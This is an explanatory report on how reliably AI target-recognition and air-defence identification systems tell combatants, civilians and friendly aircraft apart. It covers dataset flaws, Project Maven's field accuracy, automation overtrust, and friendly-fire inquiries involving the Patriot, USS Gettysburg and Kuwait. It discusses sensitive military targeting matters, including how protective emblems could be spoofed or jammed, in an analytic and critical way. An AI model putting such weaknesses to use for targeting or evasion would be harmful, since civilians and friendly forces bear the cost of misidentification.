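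Public image collections often don't separate combatants from civilians. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (Shuvo, Panth and colleagues, 2026) used 1,700 drone images with seven categories, including "soldier" but not "civilian". A detector trained on them can only label a farmer as a soldier or leave him out, because it has no other category for people. The team also made "thermal" and "night vision" versions by recolouring the daytime pictures, which adds no information about heat or darkness.

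Software trained to use uniforms as a substitute for combatant status learns to recognise clothing. It would miss fighters in jeans and flag hunters in camouflage jackets. It would also flag army medics and soldiers who have surrendered, because they still wear uniform.

Staged scenes give reliable labels because the director assigns the roles. *Eye in the Sky* (2018) used a drone flying at 2 to 8 metres to film 25 people aged 18 to 25 acting out punching, kicking, stabbing, strangling and shooting. Almost half the people in the images are being violent, a much higher share than on almost any real street. Actors also tend to make their actions clear to the camera. *Estimation of Human Condition at Disaster Site Using Aerial Drone Images* (2023) used 20 extras, dressed to match their roles as office workers, a runner, police and others. If a role always goes with one costume and one kind of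 behaviour, a model can learn to rely on the costume instead of the behaviour.

Web images are plentiful, but they show only what people chose to upload. A warring party is more likely to publish footage of a successful strike than of farmers walking to their fields, and viewers must often rely on its account of who the people were. Coverage also varies by place. *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (2026) reports that public collections of weapon images poorly represented public places in India, and describes 15 scenes filmed for the study.

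### Emblems that machines can read

If a camera cannot see a person's status, the person or building could transmit it, much as a friendly aircraft does. Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, propose a version of the red cross for weapons whose operators are too far away to see a flag. For a hospital, it would work roughly like this:

1. A beacon on the hospital sends out a radar signal.
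2. The approaching weapon works out where the signal comes from and checks a database for a protected site at that position.
3. It sends a radio query to an electronic tag at the hospital.
4. If the tag replies correctly, the weapon breaks off the attack or asks a human operator to decide.

Wounded and surrendering soldiers have no beacon, so Hinck and colleagues suggest tagging all portable weapons and treating anyone without a tag as protected. In identification friend or foe, by contrast, an aircraft that doesn't reply is treated as unknown. The tagging rule would favour civilians, but every manufacturer would have to fit the tags and every army would have to add them to its existing rifles. A fighter could gain protection by removing his tag, and a wounded soldier lying beside his rifle would still appear armed. The team's alternative is to train software on drone videos from the internet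 to recognise injury and surrender from posture, but this brings back the problems of web data.

The emblem's main weakness is misuse. Anyone can photograph a red cross painted on an ammunition store, but a false radio signal is invisible, and the operators of a drone that turns away may never learn why. Hinck and colleagues therefore want each emblem to carry a digital certificate, like those that websites use, which a neutral body such as the ICRC could issue and revoke. The certificate would show that the emblem is genuine, but not whether someone has since moved a rocket launcher into the hospital yard. A typical certificate also takes up one to two kilobytes, while a simple tag holds about one. Jamming could block the signal, and an army could switch off emblem recognition and blame a software fault.

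### What several frames add

Video can correct some of the errors that software makes on single images, but errors often repeat from frame to frame. A rock that looks like a crouching man in one frame will usually look like one in the next. If errors were independent, a detector that wrongly flags 5 per cent of objects in each frame could cut that rate to about 0.01 per cent by requiring three detections in a row. The real gain is smaller. In one of Venkat and Anjali's tests, a short memory across frames cut false alarms from 0.20 to 0.11 per frame but did not clearly raise recall.

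The gain can be much larger when the camera moves and each view reveals something new. Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber (2020), in *Search and Rescue with Airborne Optical Sectioning*, merged thermal images from many points above a forest, so that the leaves blurred away and the ground stayed sharp. Detecting people in the merged image worked better than detecting them in each image and combining the results. Their later drone found 38 of 42 hidden people in field trials with one false alarm, according to Venkat and Anjali. It flew at about 35 metres and one metre a second, and the people had to keep still. Using thermal images also helps. *Under-Canopy Terrain Reconstruction in Dense Forests* (2026) reports 18 false alarms with merged colour images, compared with 2 for the thermal method.

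Tracking software can also combine the scores from several frames. In *An Application-Agnostic Automatic Target Recognition System Using Vision Language Models*, Palladino, Gajewski and colleagues (2024) link detections that lie close together and have similar scores for each class, then average the scores along the track. This improved their results slightly in a test on unexploded munitions, which do not move.

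In a crowd, averaging scores across frames can cause a system to flag an unarmed person. Suppose a fighter with a visible rifle scores 90 per cent for "armed" in 30 frames. He then passes a shopper, and the tracker follows the shopper by mistake for the next 30 frames, which score 10 per cent. Each frame's score is reasonable, but the track now combines two people and averages 50 per cent, so a system with a threshold of 40 per cent would flag the shopper.

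Robots can also mix up people who stay still. The robots of Hughes and colleagues treat two sightings within 2 metres of each other as the same casualty. This allows for small errors in satellite positioning, but two people lying side by side could share one record, with one person's injuries attributed to the other.

### Vision-language models in unfamiliar conditions

Vision-language models have improved greatly on clean photographs. In van Woerden and colleagues' test, the best original CLIP models scored 34.8 per cent, while the largest PE-Core model scored 88.5 per cent. Models have also become more robust to rain and snow. But the photographs were public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

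Results on unfamiliar footage are less impressive. On the private military videos, YOLO-World, a detector that accepts written descriptions of what to look for, scored 27.1 per cent. It did better than the ordinary YOLO detectors (22.3 to 24.5 per cent) but worse than RT-DETR (29.3 per cent), which does not use language. In the injury tests, a small vision-language model did best on four of the six questions, but those pictures came from the team's own collection.

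Written descriptions let users add a new target without retraining the model. Palladino and colleagues show their system picking out two medical trucks from a row of similar army trucks. In a measured test, it found and correctly named 68 per cent of 410 munitions, all of types its model had never been trained on. It did worst on artillery shells, finding and naming only 28 per cent, because a description such as "olive and shaped like a bullet" also fitted other munitions. It would be even harder to describe a civilian in words that don't fit any fighter.

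All these tests used fairly small models, many chosen to run on a drone or vehicle. The largest commercial models of 2026 may be more accurate on images with blur or snow, but none of the experiments included them.

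## Military trials and comparisons with human observers

In a military trial, the software runs on the armed forces' own sensors and soldiers have to work with its output, so a trial can reveal problems that don't appear in any collection of photographs. But armed forces seldom publish how many images they used or how they scored the software's answers. Most of the known figures come from officers' remarks or journalists' interviews.

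### The US Air Force test

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a recent test of an experimental target recognition program (Defense One, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*). The program did well with data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it was given data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25 per cent of the time, although its own confidence was 90 per cent.

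The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test cannot show which change caused the failure. The angle alone might have been enough. In Shaya's radar experiments, accuracy averaged 26 per cent when the test angle was 45 degrees from the nearest training angle. Simpson blamed the training data, and so did Missy Cummings, a researcher and former naval aviator, who said that such failures arise when too many of the training images share one vantage point. Collecting more images is harder for an air force than for a carmaker, because Russian and Chinese missiles are harder to film than pedestrians.

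Simpson found the false confidence more worrying than the errors. A program that is right 25 per cent of the time and reports 25 per cent confidence can still supply leads, because its operator knows that most of them will be wrong. Reporting 90 per cent instead encourages the operator to act. Under the rule given earlier for weighing the two errors, 90 per cent confidence justifies an attack unless a wrongful strike is more than nine times as bad as a missed missile, whereas the true figure of 25 per cent justifies one only if a wrongful strike is less than a third as bad.

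False confidence can also outweigh other evidence. If a second, independent sensor produces evidence that favours "no missile" by five to one, a probability of 25 per cent should fall to about 6 per cent. An overstated probability of 90 per cent falls only to 64 per cent, so the combined display still indicates a missile. Sending doubtful cases to a human analyst doesn't help much either, because the program flags so few cases as doubtful.

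Simpson gave a single rounded figure and did not say how many images were used or what counted as a correct answer when several missiles were in view. Military Times later made the result sound firmer by writing that the program scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", but Simpson had described a test with a second set of sensor data.

### Project Maven, from Somalia to Ukraine

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to recognise objects in drone video. It grew into the Maven Smart System, which combines these detections with many other kinds of intelligence and helps commanders choose targets. Much of what is publicly known about its accuracy comes from the journalist Katrina Manson, who interviewed hundreds of people for her 2026 book on the project.

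Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* states that a week after combat trials began, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, writes that more than half of the early detections in Somalia were wrong. These reports seem to conflict, but they could both be true if the first figure is close to recall and the second concerns precision. Software that finds 80 of 100 real objects and raises 90 false alarms has a recall of 80 per cent, yet 53 per cent of its detections are wrong.

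The operators in Somalia soon disconnected the software. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Manson says they did so because it judged each frame of video separately, which made its labels flicker on and off, and because it labelled far too many things. The team also had to decide how to mark a person on the screen, since a solid blob could hide a weapon on his shoulder while an outline would leave it visible. Of these problems, a benchmark score would reflect only the excess labels. After a Maven contractor had worked alongside the operators for a while, the software detected someone hiding in bushes during a live raid whom none of the human screeners had seen.

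Performance then fell repeatedly as the software moved to new places. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of the book, reports that the models' success rate dropped from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China that the objects were different there too, so the background may explain only part of the drop. In Ukraine, the software failed to recognise tanks and other objects in snow, and it could not tell an intact tank from one whose turret had been blown off, which made it useless for assessing battle damage. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent.

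They recovered after the team gathered satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had its suppliers retrain the models. Manson does not say how far they recovered, but she points out that retraining takes time, which an army may not have in the first days of a war.

These numbers fit the theory and the radar experiments, and the retraining suggests that missing data caused much of the loss. The numbers don't measure how much harder the Philippines was than Afghanistan. Maven had more than 1,500 algorithms in 2021 and 2022, of which the team kept about two dozen for Ukraine, so the figures may describe different software as well as different places.

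### Soldiers at 84 per cent, software at 60

Bloomberg published the best-known comparison with people in 2024. *NYT* (York, 2024), a Kyiv Independent summary of American reporting, gives its figures: soldiers correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, while the Maven software is closer to 60 per cent, falling to 30 per cent in snow. A second summary, *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, repeats the 84 and 60 per cent figures but applies them to "objects". The figures probably refer to tanks, because people who summarise an article more often drop a detail than invent one. That would also make the result worse for the software, since a tank is large and distinctive.

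Neither summary gives the number of images. With 100 for each side, a gap of 24 points would be much too large to be due to chance, but with 20 it could well be due to chance. The summaries also give no figure for soldiers in snow. White ground and poor visibility presumably hinder people too, so the gap in snow could be wider or narrower than 24 points.

Identifying a tank "84 per cent of the time" appears to describe recall, which does not count false alarms. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after its introduction in Ukraine, Maven still made ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. If an area of 100 square kilometres contained 50 tanks, software with 60 per cent recall would find 30 of them and make 1,000 false detections at that rate, for a precision of about 3 per cent. Precision for tanks is probably higher, since the ten errors may include every kind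 of object the software looks for.

Maven's developers responded to unfavourable comparisons by telling Manson that people and software do different jobs, because the software can scan far more ground than any team of analysts and then pass its finds to a person. Their argument holds up to a point. If there are a thousand images with one tank in each, and soldiers have time to examine only a hundred, the soldiers find 84 tanks and the software finds 600. But someone still has to sort those 600 from the false alarms. The developers also said they had struggled to judge their algorithms because they lacked a human baseline, which is a reason for caution about the 84 per cent figure for soldiers.

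### Accuracy since 2024

Officials have since published claims of progress but few measurements. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over the image-analysis part of Maven in 2023. Its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists among the project's achievements improving its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". It gives no figures, and the wording does not make clear whether the models have reached that level.

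Its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said in The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence* that delay in the system had improved by 80 per cent in a year, which is a measure of speed. He also explained why the task is much harder than matching a traveller's face at an airport. The face fills about 80 per cent of the picture, while a target seen from space fills about 0.02 per cent, or roughly 14 by 14 pixels in an image of 1,000 by 1,000. The detectors that Liezenga and colleagues tested did very badly on aerial objects of that size.

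The agency has also written formal evaluation criteria and accredited two models, one of them Maven's, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. Accreditation is some evidence of competent testing, but an outsider can't learn from it alone how well a model performs in snow.

*Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), by SCSP, an American think tank on technology and national security, disagrees with the sceptics. It describes computer vision for intelligence images as mature and says that the remaining problem is adoption. SCSP is thinking of two uses, which are detecting changes from a known baseline and tracking objects such as vehicles and launchers over time. Detecting changes involves comparing a place with its own past, which removes much of the difficulty of an unfamiliar setting, so SCSP may be right about this use even though Maven did badly when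 it first arrived in Ukraine. Tracking, however, depends on recognising the same objects that Maven failed to recognise there.

The most recent trials outside the agency concern ships. In 2023 the Maven team began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and the resulting software has recognised a Chinese destroyer in demonstrations for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy "is not where anyone would want it to be", even though open water has little clutter and should be one of the easier settings. She also said that a splash of spray on a drone boat's only lens could interrupt tracking. She adds in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that automatic target recognition has not succeeded aboard these drones, partly because of late delivery and the difficulty of fitting the software to boats from many manufacturers.

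### What exercises and demonstrations can show

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps tested Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. For *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) interviewed participants and watched one exercise in 2023. Each series starts with simple simulations and ends with units firing live rounds at practice targets, and developers revise the software in 90-day cycles. During one period of changing weather, soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse and had the developers improve it for a wider range of conditions.

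People noticed the decline without waiting for a formal test because they could see that the answers were wrong, which is useful evidence about how an army can respond to distribution shift. In an exercise, whoever placed the targets knows where they are, but in a war people may never find out that a destroyed vehicle was a farmer's lorry.

The corps mostly judged progress by the efficiency of targeting. Probasco reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. This is a large saving in labour, but it gives little indication of how many targets were misidentified.

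Manufacturers' demonstrations are weaker evidence still, though their failures can be informative. In October 2020 an executive of a military sensor company presented a targeting algorithm that he said could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. According to Popular Science, the algorithm in the demonstration video marked a tree and a man walking through a car park as identical targets. Companies normally show their products at their best, so such a basic error suggests that similar errors were not rare. However, one scene is not enough to estimate an error rate, and the algorithm was advertised for distinguishing vehicles, not people.

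### How reliable people are

Human accuracy also depends on the setting. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images modelled on airport baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. If the test on which the soldiers scored 84 per cent was full of tanks, they might do considerably worse on a long shift over empty countryside. Rarity alone does not lower the recall of software that judges each image separately.

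Drone crews work under much the same conditions. Manson describes teams of five who watched video all day and still missed a lot. In one case from her book, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd who had walked into view just before a planned strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, the software detected him in less than a second. This supports using software to help protect civilians, but it is only one case, and nobody has published how often the software mistook other objects for people in similar footage.

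Trained observers can mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy one even when they see it directly. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq detected two slow aircraft on radar, which were US Army Black Hawk helicopters carrying American, allied and Kurdish personnel. The fighters sent identification friend or foe (IFF) queries. The helicopters were using the wrong code for that area in one mode, and a second mode did not give a steady friendly reply.

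The pilots therefore flew past the helicopters to look at them. The lead pilot identified them as Hinds, a Soviet-designed type that Iraq flew. His wingman made his own pass and reported seeing two helicopters, without clearly confirming the type, and the leader took this as agreement. The pilots shot down both helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard.

Several operating conditions made the mistake easier to make. The pilots passed at high speed and saw the helicopters only briefly, from above. The Black Hawks carried external fuel tanks, which made their outline more like that of the Hind, which has stub wings for weapons. The pilots also believed that no friendly aircraft had entered the zone before them. An airborne radar crew that had earlier been in contact with the helicopters did not correct the pilots.

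The wingman's second look added almost no protection because he shared the leader's briefing, angle of view and failed electronic query. Two observers with the same information and expectations are likely to make the same mistake.

A member of the Maven team who had witnessed a different friendly-fire attack, in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot". Software does not get tired or misunderstand a wingman's radio call, but it can make errors similar to those caused by human expectations. The network in Shaya's tests, for example, usually labelled poorly documented vehicles as familiar ones.

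### Whether a human check closes the gap

The usual safeguard is to have a person approve each alert. This can remove false alarms, but it can't recover a target that the software missed. If the software finds 60 per cent of the tanks and a soldier then recognises 84 per cent of those, together they find about 50 per cent, assuming their errors are independent. The soldier would have found 84 per cent by searching the same images alone.

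The number of false alarms a person removes depends on how independently of the robot that person judges. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) tested this in two experiments using a simulated drone mission. Volunteers briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then classified an unmarked image from memory and decided whether to fire. After their first answer, a robot gave its opinion, and they could change their minds. The robot disagreed at random, yet in both experiments the volunteers reversed their judgement most of the time when it disagreed, and their accuracy fell substantially.

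The effect on a weapon could be large. In the invented example below, software raises 100 alerts and 25 are right, as in the Air Force test. A reviewer judging alone would approve 84 per cent of the real targets and 16 per cent of the false alerts. A deferential reviewer forms the same first opinions but gives way to the software in 60 per cent of disagreements.

| | Real targets approved | Others approved | Precision |
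|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 25 | 75 | 25% |
| Independent reviewer | 21 | 12 | 64% |
| Deferential reviewer | 23 | 50 | 32% |

The deferential reviewer is just as skilled as the independent one, but most of the benefit of the check has gone.

The experiment probably overstates the danger in some respects. The volunteers were not trained drone crews, and the task was deliberately hard, which makes people more likely to follow advice. The advice was also random, so deferring to it could not improve their decisions as deferring to good software can. Still, crews of Patriot air-defence batteries have trusted real automation in a similar way, with fatal results.

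People can also trust software too little. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) asked students to look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain at a US Army base, with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable one, unless the researchers explained why it might err. The explanation restored their trust, even when the aid did not deserve it. The operators who disconnected Maven in Somalia may have reacted similarly, though they had good reason, since more than half of its detections were wrong.

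Time pressure makes independent judgement harder. One officer described approving Maven's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." According to GZERO Media (2026), adding large language models raised the number of targets the system could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, or one every 17 seconds around the clock. In the same source, Manson says commanders still make the final decision but are losing the ability to cross-check it. Many people share the work, so 17 seconds is not the time each target receives. The military has not published how long reviewers spend on each target or how often they reject an alert.

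A reviewer may also approve a correct detection without knowing whether it shows combatants or civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he was telling the truth, the software correctly recognised the vehicle, but the people failed to establish who was in it. The number of other strikes that relied on Maven in those years is classified. In other cases, the person and the software may depend on the same faulty records, a problem that The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*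 raises about the strike on a school in Minab.

Better information about the software's errors can make the check more effective. In *Trust and reliance on an automated combat identification system*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) gave volunteers in a simulated battle an aid that identified some soldiers as friends and labelled the rest "unknown". As with a real identification system, "unknown" did not always mean hostile. Participants who knew how often "unknown" soldiers were hostile relied on the label more appropriately than those who had to work it out. But that proportion changes with the mix of friends and enemies, so an operator needs a figure for the system's current setting, whereas the Air Force program would have given its operator a figure of 90 per cent.

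## Friendly-fire investigations in air defence

Air defence crews sometimes shoot down friendly aircraft, even though air defence seems to be one of the easier settings for telling friend from foe. An aircraft stands out against the sky, friendly ones carry transponders, and their own side knows where it has sent them. The inquiries that follow these shootdowns often explain more than a trial does, because investigators can question the people involved and examine the equipment. The clutter in these cases is mostly friendly aircraft, so it grows as an air force flies more.

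### How identification friend or foe works and fails

An identification friend or foe (IFF) check takes four steps:

1. A ground battery, ship or fighter tracks an object on radar and sends a coded radio query towards it.
2. A transponder on a friendly aircraft recognises the code and sends back a coded reply.
3. The sender checks the reply and uses its direction and delay to work out where it came from.
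4. Software matches that position to a radar track and marks the track as friendly on the display.

A fault at any step can leave a friend unidentified. The transponder may be off, broken or set to the wrong code, as it was in the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown. The equipment that sent the query may fail to read a valid reply, or the software may match the reply to the wrong track or keep showing an old one. An operator who sees an unmarked track often can't tell whether the aircraft failed to reply or the system mishandled its reply.

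In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, a former US Air Force pilot explains that a fighter pilot who gets no friendly reply then identifies the aircraft by eye. He says even an aircraft with its transponder off is not a legitimate target unless it shows hostile intent. The crew of a ground battery can't approach an aircraft to identify it, and they have little time to consult anyone else when a ballistic missile is incoming.

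When an object does not answer an identification query, the chance that it is hostile depends on the mix of friendly aircraft and enemy missiles in the air. Suppose that 1 per cent of friendly flights fail to answer and that missiles never answer. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties (single flights by one aircraft), and nine ballistic missiles threatened the areas it was defending. At that failure rate, about 410 friendly flights would have been silent, and 98 per cent of the silent objects would have been friendly. In a mass attack with 300 missiles and 1,000 friendly flights, only 10 friendly flights would be silent, and 97 per cent of the silent objects would be missiles.

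### The Patriot in Iraq

The Patriot is a US Army system of radars, computers and missile launchers. In 2003 its job was to stop ballistic missiles, and it had no assigned role against aircraft. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, judged its missile defence a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. No missile caused damage or loss of life.

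Patriot units also shot down two friendly jets, killing three aircrew. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that the system classified one, a British Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile and the other, a US Navy F/A-18, as a ballistic missile. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's study of how Patriot crews had performed.

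Neither Hawley nor the Defense Science Board explains which features led the software to classify the Tornado as a missile. Its direction probably contributed, since an anti-radiation missile flies towards the radar, as does a jet whose route home passes over it. IFF should have resolved the doubt, but New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reports that the Tornado's transponder failed to identify it as friendly, and that the Patriot crew lacked training and a piece of equipment that might have prevented the attack.

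The loss of the F/A-18 is more complicated. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, tells it differently from his earlier report. After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Events then went as follows:

1. Electromagnetic interference produced a false radar track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile.
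2. The tactical director at battalion level gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare.
3. The batteries below him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.
4. Near the predicted meeting point the interceptor switched on its own seeker. There was no ballistic missile to find, and it found the F/A-18.

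If this account is right, the software on the ground tracked a missile that did not exist near the F/A-18, rather than mistaking the jet for a missile. Even a perfect transponder might not have helped, because no aircraft was at the false track's position to answer a query. The Defense Science Board and Hawley's 2007 report describe the event simply as a misclassification. This later account is more specific, but Hawley wrote it as a personal recollection 14 years after the event, and the official inquiries are classified.

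The Defense Science Board identified weaknesses beyond the two wrong labels. The IFF version then in use, Mode 4, "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had mustered the support for a robust fix. The Patriot, the Air Force's AWACS radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships could not reliably exchange data or match their tracks of the same object. Even a battery's closest link, to its own battalion headquarters, was weak in some cases.

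In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

### An automatic mode built for a different war

In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, and a country under nuclear attack will accept a high risk of error. The Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and a track is easier to misread.

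Hawley calls the automatic mode "brittle", meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army's first guidance, in the 1980s, was not to use it. That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when crews needed the speed of automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army ended the war confident in the system.

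Hawley reports that a series of operational tests before 2003 had shown that the Patriot could misclassify tracks, but software upgrades did not fully fix the problem and crews did not learn about it in training. The organisation's culture emphasised "trusting the system without question". Crews practised fixed drills more than judgement, and units often gave key positions to inexperienced soldiers. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that the Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

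Hawley has argued for caution about the automatic mode since 1992, so the accidents supported a view he already held. But the Defense Science Board reached a similar conclusion. It found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. It considered this approach suited to heavy missile attacks but "a poor match" for Iraq. It recommended more operator control and safe corridors for returning aircraft. Such corridors simplify the setting because an aircraft's position then helps show whose side it is on.

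### Two errors in 41,000 sorties

The Patriot's record in Iraq looks excellent or alarming depending on the denominator:

- Per friendly sortie: 2 ÷ 41,000, or about 1 in 20,000.
- Per engagement: 2 ÷ 11, or 18 per cent.

Both figures are correct. The first resembles a false-alarm rate, and the second is the share of engagements that were wrong, which is one minus precision. They differ so much because friendly flights vastly outnumbered enemy missiles.

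The table applies the error rate per sortie to other airspaces to show how much the second figure depends on the setting. It assumes that the system engages every enemy missile.

| Situation | Friendly sorties | Enemy missiles | Expected wrongful engagements | Share of engagements that are wrongful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 41,000 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| Same number of flights, one missile | 41,000 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
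| Mass missile attack | 1,000 | 300 | 0.05 | 0.02% |

In the mass attack, only about one engagement in 6,000 would hit a friend. A commander there could reasonably leave the system on automatic, and a crew that stopped to question each track might let a missile through. In Iraq, the same protocol produced about one wrongful engagement for every five correct ones.

For only one engagement in a hundred to have been wrongful in Iraq, the error rate would have had to be about 1 in 450,000 sorties, some 22 times lower than it was. The rule for error-free trials given earlier implies that demonstrating that rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about 1.35 million friendly sorties without a mistake, or 33 air campaigns of the same size.

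The figure of 1 in 20,000 is also very uncertain. If the two errors were independent, the underlying rate could plausibly have been between about 1 in 170,000 and 1 in 5,700. The share of wrongful engagements could have been between 2 and 52 per cent.

Counting sorties also understates the opportunities for error. One flight could pass several of the 60 or so Patriot units, and each unit could assess it many times. If every flight had passed every unit once, there would have been about 2.5 million encounters and one error for every 1.2 million of them. The Defense Science Board likewise put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions, and noted that with that many, even a very unlikely failure could cause an accident. But some flights may never have come near a battery, and those offered no opportunity for error.

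A rate per sortie suits the Tornado accident better than the loss of the F/A-18. More flights past a battery mean more chances to misclassify a jet, as happened with the Tornado. But if interference created the track that led to the loss of the F/A-18, the number of false tracks depends on how many radars are running, for how long, and how close they are to other transmitters. A mass attack could bring more interference, debris and crew fatigue, so the bottom row of the table may be too optimistic.

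### USS *Gettysburg*

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile struck. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. Marine Corps Times reports that the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

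The *Gettysburg* uses Aegis, a combat system that connects a ship's radar, computers and weapons. The captain decided to shoot that night, whereas a Patriot in automatic mode fires by itself. The crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile launched by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that was attacking the strike group with missiles and drones. A jet coming in to land on a carrier descends towards the ships, much as such a missile might, which may have made the mistake easier.

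The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. The findings quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* include faults in almost every source of information the crew had:

- The IFF equipment failed intermittently and in several ways. It showed out-of-date replies, failed to display replies in Mode 5, the newest encrypted version, and did not match replies to the radar picture shared between ships and aircraft.
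- Link 16, the data link through which friendly units report their positions, had been unreliable for weeks. It went down for about three hours on the evening of the attack, according to Marine Corps Times, and came back more than two hours before the missiles were fired.
- The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing.
- A radar aircraft overhead, which could have filled the gap, had radar problems of its own.

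The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft were back on the carrier, and they tagged the two jets as "unknown". They assumed that IFF and Link 16 were working. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a shift change had brought in operators who did not know about the IFF fault.

An operator who assumes the ship's equipment is working can take a missing reply as strong evidence that a track is a missile. In an invented example, the operator thinks a track has a 10 per cent chance of being a missile. If only 1 per cent of friendly jets fail to answer, a missing reply raises that chance to 92 per cent. If the ship's equipment is broken and shows no replies from anyone, the chance is still 10 per cent. The operator can reason correctly from the display and still be badly wrong, because nobody has told them the equipment is faulty.

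Other failures were in planning and coordination, not sensors. The *Gettysburg* was responsible for the strike group's air defence, but it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and took no part in planning that day's air strikes. The air-defence commander had not fully approved the air wing's plan for air defence, and not every unit received it. When the Houthis responded sooner than expected, the strike group reassigned attack jets to defend the ships, which surprised the captain enough that he called his superiors.

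The mistake also took too long to stop. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us", but according to Marine Corps Times, the battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that people on the *Gettysburg* ignored or did not hear calls to stop.

Investigators still held the captain responsible. They judged his decision wrong given all the information he had, and called it "neither responsible nor prudent". They acknowledged that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had left him with a poor picture of what was happening, which his team could not correct. They concluded that action at several levels could have prevented the attack. The Navy had relieved the captain of command about a month after the incident. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the investigation, wrote that he too had failed, by not assessing the combined risk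 from poor equipment and a strike group that lacked practice.

The U.S. Navy's summary lists a lack of joint training, of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and of cohesion across the group. All three concern people, and someone who read only the summary might not learn that the IFF equipment was faulty. Navy officials told reporters that the IFF problem was not limited to cruisers and that the Navy had since spent over $55 million correcting flaws in Aegis.

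### Kuwait and the temptation to blame automation

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, the US Air Force lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the fighters down by mistake during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones.

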